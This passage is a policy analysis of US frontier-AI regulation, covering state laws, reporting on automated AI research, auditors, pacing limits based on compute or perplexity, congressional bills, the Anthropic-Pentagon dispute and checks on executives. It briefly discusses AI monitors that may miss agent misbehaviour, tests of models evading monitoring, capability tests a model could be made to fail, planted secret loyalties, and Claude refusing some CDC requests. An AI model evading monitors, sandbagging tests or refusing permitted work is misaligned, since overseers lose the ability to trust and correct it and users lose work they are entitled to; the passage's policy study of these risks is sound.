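SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could end most of this reporting. In 2025, Congress rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That November, 36 state attorneys general opposed another attempt to block state regulation, this time through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. The Decoder's *California passes first sweeping AI safety law* mentions another proposal by Senator Ted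 Cruz to let companies opt out of certain rules for up to ten years.

Donald Trump also ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Illinois went further than those two laws by passing the first American law that requires outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

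California and New York also let companies satisfy state incident reporting rules by following equivalent or stricter federal ones that the state's regulator has approved. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls this federal reciprocity. New York would still receive copies of the reports.

### Figures that could reveal an explosion

Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider making companies report standard figures on automated research to governments and outside auditors. To judge how likely an intelligence explosion is, a regulator would need to know how a company divides its research spending among staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. These figures would help settle the disputes about r and whether chips limit progress. To detect an explosion that has already started, the regulator would need to know how much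 of the research is automated and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient.

Suppose a company reports that its software's efficiency doubled in 4.5 months, then in 3.4 and then in 2.6, while its compute for experiments stayed the same. Progress would be speeding up without more chips, as it would in a software-driven explosion. If compute had also doubled each time, the extra chips might explain the acceleration.

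These three doublings take about ten and a half months. In Chan and colleagues' accelerating case, progress reaches ten times its original pace after 17 months. The regulator would therefore have up to six and a half months' warning, or as little as three and a half if reports came quarterly. Real figures would be much less clear, as METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic showed. Regular reports could justify a closer investigation before they could prove an explosion had begun.

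Companies already collect some of these figures, and Anthropic has chosen to publish the share of its research that AI does with little supervision. A common definition would let a regulator compare companies and would make it harder for them to stop publishing when the numbers became awkward.

Chan and colleagues also want information about oversight, including how a company decides to use a research model more widely, where AI influences important research decisions, and what goes wrong internally. Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure, so that a company could not avoid the duties by calling the system experimental. They also consider applying the duties to any model that uses more than a set amount of compute. A regulator could check compute more easily, but it may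 be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

California may adopt some of these ideas. In November, an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. It also recommended powers to stop or limit AI development. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel also wanted companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours and the state to protect contractors and former employees who blow the whistle. The recommendations have no force until the legislature, which returns on 7 December, acts on them.

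### Auditors and inspectors

Someone needs to check the reports that AI companies write. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers could require a government body or accredited auditor to test an AI system before its developer uses it internally. Outsiders could then object before the model helped build its successor, whereas a quarterly report would arrive afterwards.

Because a single test suits a fixed model better than one that changes every day, Chan and colleagues also propose placing outsiders inside certain companies to audit or supervise their research continuously. Their precedents are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which bases inspectors at nuclear plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Unlike Anthropic's voluntary arrangement with METR, such supervision would not depend on the company's consent.

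In September, California's Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for organisations that independently check AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the governor's panel wants independent testing to be compulsory throughout training, development and deployment. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed organisations would check the systems and give the state their unredacted findings. That would be a major change from METR's report on Anthropic, which was heavily redacted.

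### Secrecy, independence and cost

Companies have real trade secrets to protect. In December 2025, xAI challenged a different Californian law, which requires developers to reveal information about their training data. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). This objection is strongest against public disclosure. Confidential reports to a regulator would protect most of a company's secrets, and Kwon and Casper point out that bank, nuclear and drug regulators already handle such information. But an agency that held the secrets of every frontier AI company would be an obvious target for spies, so it would need much better security than most state offices have.

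Detailed reports could also help rivals accelerate, one of the reasons Anthropic gave for its redactions. A regulator can reduce this danger by asking for results instead of methods. A rival that learns a company's algorithms became twice as efficient in three months still won't know how to achieve the same. But it might decide to spend more on automated research, which is a reason to keep recent figures confidential and publish them later.

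Giving the information only to the government would make it easier for officials to favour one company over the rest, the abuse Chan and colleagues warn about. Sharing the reports with legislators and independent auditors would make such abuse harder to hide but would also increase the risk of leaks.

Auditors may hesitate to criticise companies that can refuse to work with them again. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The governor's panel therefore suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, and that it be able to revoke the licence of any auditor that lost its independence. Assigning auditors seems the most important improvement on the voluntary arrangements, because companies could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work.

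It would not remove every conflict of interest, because few people have the necessary expertise and many of them move between the companies and the organisations that oversee them. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the Californian office that receives companies' reports. These moves do not show that anyone was biased, but an auditor who hopes to work for a company may be reluctant to embarrass it. Waiting periods between such jobs would help, but they would also make auditors harder to recruit.

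The direct cost is modest. If a regulator placed six people, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, in each of six companies, at an assumed cost of $1 million a person, it would spend $36 million a year, or about 0.03 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue in August. New York already plans to charge large developers the cost of running its system.

Delay could be a much bigger burden on the companies. If a company that produced a new model every four months had to wait a month for an audit before using each one, its development cycle would be a quarter longer. Competitors under the same law would face the same delay, but foreign ones might not. Inspectors already inside the company could shorten the wait by following a model throughout its training, so a permanent team might slow research less than a separate audit of every new model.

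## Proposals to limit the pace of AI development

A government could learn from reports and inspections that AI research was accelerating, but someone would still need the means to slow it down. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers could agree to cap this growth at a certain rate per year. It also proposed an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. OpenAI did not say what the rate should be or how to measure it, and companies and legislators still disagree about both.

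### What a limit could attach to

| Limit on | How to measure it | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Count chips and running time | Use better algorithms to get more from the same compute |
| Capability | Test the finished model, or measure how well it predicts text | Make the model score badly, or improve it after the test |
| Share of research done by AI | Sample research tasks and record who led them | Have a person sign off work that AI did |
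| Time between generations | Record when a model finishes training and when it starts doing research | Improve one model continuously, or describe the research as safety work |

Compute is the easiest of these for outsiders to check, but it has become a poor guide to capability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers were relying on the link between larger pre-training runs and better models just as companies were turning to other methods. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic has since disclosed that it used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier. California and New York use that figure as the threshold in their laws. A ceiling on compute at the same level would not have stopped Anthropic from training these models.

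A cap on AI's share of research would address the concern more directly but would be easier to evade. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's research work but takes part in more than 90 per cent. If a cap applied only to work that AI led, a company could comply by having engineers approve the AI's plans with little review.

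Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking how well companies oversee their AI agents. Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents, and its monitors had blocked about one in 47,000. A low block rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss a lot, so it would be a poor basis for a limit until outsiders had tested the monitors.

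A compulsory wait before a new model may help build its successor could lengthen each round of development, and Ord considers the length of these rounds decisive. In Chan and colleagues' accelerating case, software quality doubles nine times in about 17 months, and the ninth doubling takes only 16 days. If each doubling required a new generation of model, a legal minimum of 60 days between generations would stretch the nine doublings to about 23 months, and a 90-day minimum would stretch them to about 29. A 14-day minimum, the wait Anthropic has adopted, would change nothing because every doubling already takes longer than that.

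Requiring each doubling of software quality to take at least 90 days would also shrink the leader's advantage. Without a limit, a company three months ahead of its rival ends up with software about 15 times as good. Under the limit, the same lead would make its software at most about twice as good.

These results assume that companies cannot fit more improvement into each generation, but a waiting rule would give them a reason to try. They could also keep doing research with the previous model while they waited. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that policymakers consider limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Anthropic's own waiting rule exempts safety, security and alignment work, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which research qualifies.

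### What the companies propose

On 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined five principles for American legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises them:

1. Companies must assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Outside evaluators work inside companies with employee-like access.
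4. Companies wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones.
5. Companies must meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The fourth principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but doubts that risk reports and tests would constrain a company that wanted to game them. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework for complying with California's law and a separate safety policy that it treats as the real one.

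In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the main House bill and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Amodei's essay, published about six weeks later, goes much further. The legislative text that Anthropic supports next year will be better evidence of its position than either document.

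OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on the same day as Amodei's essay, calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor the model.

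OpenAI's limit would apply even to a perfectly obedient system, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding, so it could also limit what a company's leaders could do with an obedient model. But the proposal names no regulator or penalty. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

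### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model predicts three words and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called the pre-training loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.92 for the second. Real models predict tokens, which are often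 parts of words.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the log-perplexity of the company's models on a collection of its own code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they have achieved a specific advance in monitoring, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

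Pachocki argues for perplexity because it has stayed informative for years, while models have outgrown one benchmark after another. It would also capture improvements in algorithms, which a limit on compute would miss. He concedes that companies use different data, that perplexity doesn't correspond to any practical task, that nobody knows the lowest possible score, and that it leaves out improvements made after pre-training.

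Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, based his reply on that last weakness. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own curve, but saw three problems with using loss as a limit. One is that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable while barely changing its loss. Faisal and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* give his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

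| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable model in the table.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as good (凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). His last objection is that a cap on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that companies could also use the time to find better ways of training.

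These are strong objections to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining perplexity with other measures. Kaplan also accepts part of Pachocki's reasoning, that models with stronger pre-training can do more thinking without writing it down. This makes them harder to monitor, and a limit on pre-training would address the problem directly.

Kaplan would add an overall capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI accelerates AI research. Outside auditors would check the figures. But a company could keep its capability score low by testing the model before finishing its reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies' perplexity scores are hard to compare because their data and their models' ways of splitting text into tokens differ. A regulator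 could avoid much of this problem by comparing each company's new models with its earlier ones, on a fixed text that an auditor kept secret.

### Three proposals in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December.

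| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan; Trahan has since revised it | Senator Adam Schiff | A draft with one Republican backer |
| Main requirements | Published information, risk plans, incident reports and outside review | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Government evaluators inside companies; liability when models harm third parties in unintended ways |
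| Limit on pace | No general limit | No general limit | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power could apply to a model that a company used only internally. But the "imminent" standard would be hard to meet for an acceleration that might look harmless until its last few months. Transformer also notes that Trahan's revised version sets no binding safety standards.

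The act originally would have barred states from setting their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision of 19 November would allow state laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The act also uses the 10^26 threshold, which most Claude models released in 2026 would not have reached.

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement is stronger, but it applies at release, so a company could go through several generations of automated research before it had anything to submit. Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act provides for a limit on the pace of development, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

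A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to maintain ways of shutting down their systems. An order to stop a model can be carried out only if shutting it down is technically possible.

### The case for a halt

Some people reject pacing because they think nobody should build superintelligence at all. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban it permanently. Their definition, quoted by WLRN, covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" and those able to dominate people, including by overthrowing the US government. The bill addresses the political danger more directly than the three main proposals do.

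The argument for a ban is that slowing AI development helps only if people can learn to control superintelligent AI in the time gained. Otherwise, it only delays the same outcome. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz argues that plans that involve building superintelligence either hand control to AI or would quickly break down. He also criticises plans to improve safety step by step, because they need a cap on the rate of progress. Boaz Barak, who favours such an approach, does not know a good way to set one.

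Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Neither company says what evidence would make it stop, which leaves the decision to the people with the most to lose from stopping. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant developer, since that would remove his objection about authoritarian states.

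A ban also has practical problems. AI already outperforms almost everyone at mathematics, so a court would have to decide how broad an AI's abilities must be before they count as matching human performance. A permanent ban would give up benefits that people might one day obtain safely. It would also need inspections at least as intrusive as those for pacing, because a company or state that secretly broke it would have no lawful rivals with equally capable AI.

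### Agreements between rivals

An agreement between companies to slow AI development could violate antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to limit output. A good purpose is not enough to make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that such bidding would endanger the public.

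OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that limiting dangerous capabilities differs from limiting production, but that would be legally risky. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that companies could adopt individually, which is legally safer than a signed pact, but a court could still find an agreement if the companies had settled the limits together. There is also good reason to restrict such agreements, because a deal among a few leading companies about who may advance, and when, could protect them from newer competitors. Congress could avoid most of this problem by setting the limit itself or by giving companies a narrow exemption under public supervision.

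### Whether China would overtake

Amodei says the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the effects of a slowdown. Chinese models trail the American frontier by about seven months, measured by release dates. The article adds two months because American companies often wait longer to release their best models.

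Chinese developers also depend on American progress. They train on the output of American models (distillation), copy techniques that others have shown to work, and buy training materials more cheaply once they are no longer new. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute, which by itself should give them a lead of around 13 months. By one estimate, distillation removes about half of that lead. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

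Amodei's proposal fits narrowly within this margin. Three 90-day waits in a year add up to nine months, about the whole estimated lead. But the United States would lose that much only if all American progress stopped during each wait and Chinese progress did not slow at all, and neither is likely. On these figures, the United States could adopt a moderate limit without an agreement with China and still keep its lead, but a halt of several years would require an agreement.

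The estimates are based on little evidence, and they would become less reliable if a Chinese company automated its own research. They also depend on China remaining short of chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a push in Congress for stricter export controls and allegations that Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China.

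More evidence may not settle the political argument. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough before slowing down and got no clear answer. Policymakers who want to be further ahead first can always ask for a larger lead, and one way to get it is to automate AI research, which pacing is supposed to control.

### Verification and threats between states

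An international limit would need a way to catch cheating. *Verifying international agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. Many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested, and Baker and colleagues warn that the verification system would need protection against abuse.

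Inspectors could count large data centres fairly easily, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a country's existing chips were being used to serve customers or to improve AI. A software-driven intelligence explosion could happen on those existing chips. Chan and colleagues therefore propose closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, including ways to pause that work without shutting down everything else. They cite *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, on both verification and deterring other countries. Cooperation is much more modest for now. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

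Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states might restrain each other without a treaty. If one country seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project, first covertly and eventually by attacking data centres. Fear of this would discourage every country from racing. The paper calls this deterrent mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

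Critics, including researchers at the think tank RAND, question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Satellites can detect a missile launch within moments, but spies would have to judge from incomplete evidence whether a rival's AI had become too capable. A mistaken judgement could start a war between nuclear powers. Chan and colleagues suggest that countries clarify in advance whether and how they would deter one another, and practise with war games. Even if deterrence between states worked, it would not protect citizens from a government that used AI against them.

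### The costs of delay

Slowing AI development has drawbacks for people who never chose to take part in the race. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other benefits years or decades earlier. Even a few months' delay could matter greatly to people who are already ill, and defenders against cyberattacks also need good models. A delay is easier to justify if companies use the extra time for safety. Anthropic used 6 per cent of its research and development compute for safety work in one week of July, according to Infobae, so a delay that left this share unchanged would produce relatively little safety work.

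In September, Donald Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown. He argued that no industry's leaders had ever asked for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN, and he called the idea of AI destroying the world a hoax. But companies can sensibly ask for a rule that binds everyone if none of them wants to slow down alone. They may also hope to shape the rule in their favour. Trump softened a little in November, when Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reported him saying that he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the US far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation".

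### What could be in force in time

METR found that Anthropic's progress had already roughly doubled. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pre-training could come as early as 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. There is time for nearly every measure described here on Erdil's timetable, but for very few if Pachocki is right.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is already in effect, but it is short and Anthropic can end it. The companies could adopt a common limit within months if they agreed on a measure and found a lawful way to coordinate. Legislation will be slower. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach a vote in December. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its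 sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then have majorities of at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would normally need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto by Trump. In February, the White House called even a Utah Republican's state bill on AI transparency "unfixable", and the bill failed in the state senate.

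If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of its measures would start in September 2028, too late for an acceleration that began in 2027. An international verification system would probably take even longer. A narrow federal law would have the best chance of taking effect in time. It could combine the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend development with a compulsory wait between model generations, both effective as soon as the president signed the law. Neither measure would need an agreed measure of capability, though someone would have to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered. Evaluators already inside the companies could check when a model finished training and when it began to do research.

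## Proposals to keep company leaders and governments in check

A law strong enough to stop a company's leaders from using AI to gain power also gives the government more power over AI. An official who can suspend research could do so at every developer except a favoured one, an abuse that Chan and colleagues warn about. Milder arrangements carry some of the same risk. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies could tell governments about their internal models in exchange for energy and better security. Officials would learn more, but a company that relied on the government for its electricity would find it harder to refuse official requests.

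### Three ways to organise AI development

| | Checks it preserves | Checks it removes |
|---|---|---|
| One state-led project | Public control over company leaders; no race between domestic developers | Rival models; companies that can refuse the government |
| A few regulated companies | Rival models; the state's legal power over companies; each company's ability to refuse | Few, unless the companies collude or the government favours one |
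| Wide distribution | Strong AI in the hands of courts, opposition parties and citizens | Anyone's ability to slow development or keep dangerous capabilities from criminals |

A state-led project would put company executives under public authority, but it would also put the strongest models under a head of state who already commands the police and the army. According to the argument about coups, a single national project would add a monopoly on advanced AI to a president's legal authority, whereas company leaders may have the AI but lack that authority. Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher with only one frontier project. It advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks, and to build protections against coups into any plan to centralise. Stix and colleagues say their concerns about hidden internal models would be the same if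 companies merged into a government project.

Wide distribution has the opposite weakness. Letting anyone download the best models prevents any president or executive from monopolising them, but it also makes them impossible to withdraw. Whoever owns the most chips can still run the most copies, so wide distribution equalises power less than it seems to.

Keeping a few regulated AI companies preserves the most checks on company leaders and governments. This works only while the companies stay roughly equal and the government treats them alike. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense tested the second condition.

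### Anthropic against the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms governing the Pentagon's use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists these facts as undisputed, along with most of the events that followed.

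In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

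Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

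Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day, Emil Michael, the official whose four-page memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

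Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement provision, aimed at sabotage by an "adversary" | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by two votes to one |
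| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it, without a fair process or legal authority | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude's built-in limits would make it unreliable |
| Position in late November | In effect | In effect; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Judge Rita Lin, in California, found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government backed away from the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and Lin found that this distrust was based on the company's public criticism.

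The Washington judges looked at the earlier training stage, when Anthropic can build refusals into Claude even if it cannot change the model after delivery. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent, which said the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

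Henderson seems to have the better argument, since a supplier that states its limits in a contract is very different from a saboteur. But the majority's worry has some basis. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Unplanned refusals like these are roughly what a military customer fears.

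For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ban covering the rest of the government is not in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

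### What a company's refusal can achieve

Anthropic's refusal drew public attention to a question that might otherwise have stayed in contract negotiations, but it did much less to prevent the uses Anthropic objected to. Anthropic had no way to enforce its limits, because it could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor stop a forbidden use. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, but the ruling protected only the company's right to object and not its limits, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

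Objecting was also expensive. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic could survive that loss, but a smaller company might have given in.

The Pentagon's best argument is Hegseth's objection to "unelected tech executives" determining what the armed forces may do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a fair point even for people who share Anthropic's view of surveillance, because the next executive to refuse a government might be protecting a business interest or opposing a policy that voters had clearly chosen.

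However, "all lawful uses" leaves the executive branch to decide what the law permits. Seventeen former national security officials, including the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, also warned the appeals court that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

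Neither a supplier nor the agency that wants to use its product should make the final decision on mass surveillance. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes requiring the executive branch to get approval from Congress before it uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Today, Congress would have to pass a law to stop a use of AI, and would need two thirds of both chambers if the president vetoed it. Under O'Keefe's proposal, the system would stay off if Congress deadlocked. The protection would be weak if the president's party controlled Congress and approved every request, or if an emergency exception was loosely worded.

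The dispute also matters for proposals to slow AI development. The administration announced Anthropic's punishment four days before completing the paperwork, and it could use the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a company's work in the same way. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring the same published test for every developer, written reasons before a suspension takes effect, and a quick court hearing. Judges may still defer to the government, as the Washington court did in April when it declined to block the designation during an active military conflict.

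### Limits on company leaders

Rules on who may use internal models, and for what, are meant to stop executives from keeping the strongest AI to themselves. Stix and colleagues propose tiers of access based on what each person needs for their work, possibly with security clearances. Forethought would also limit what the models will do for anyone, so that a model doing AI research, for example, would refuse to help its user get around security or plant a secret loyalty in an AI system. These rules fail if executives are exempt or can get a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Forethought therefore wants a company's security to hold up against its own senior executives, which is much harder than keeping out hackers.

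Requiring several people to approve the most dangerous steps would stop one person from acting alone. Such steps include granting unmonitored access, changing a model's training objectives and deleting records. Suppose each of three approvers would go along with an abusive request 30 per cent of the time. If they decide independently, all three approve it only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If one executive has picked all three for their loyalty, they will tend to decide alike, and the figure could be 30 per cent or more. Somebody outside management should therefore appoint at least one of the approvers. The system could also fail if approvers faced hundreds of requests a day and stopped reading them.

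Audits for secret loyalties are meant to detect when a company sells the state an AI system that secretly serves someone else. Forethought wants auditors to examine the training data and code as well as the model. Auditors would still depend on whoever controls the records. In a state-led project, the government might be both the auditor and the party the model secretly serves, so the auditors would have to answer to a legislature or a court.

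### Limits on government AI

The US executive branch reported 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, about half of them deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, expect AI to take over work from federal employees under this administration or a later one, and think the danger to the rule of law has received too little attention. Rozenshtein had already described how AI could concentrate power in the presidency in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025). Civil servants now restrain presidents by delaying and by asking for legal advice. AI that carried out a president's wishes exactly and immediately would remove these restraints without any change in the law.

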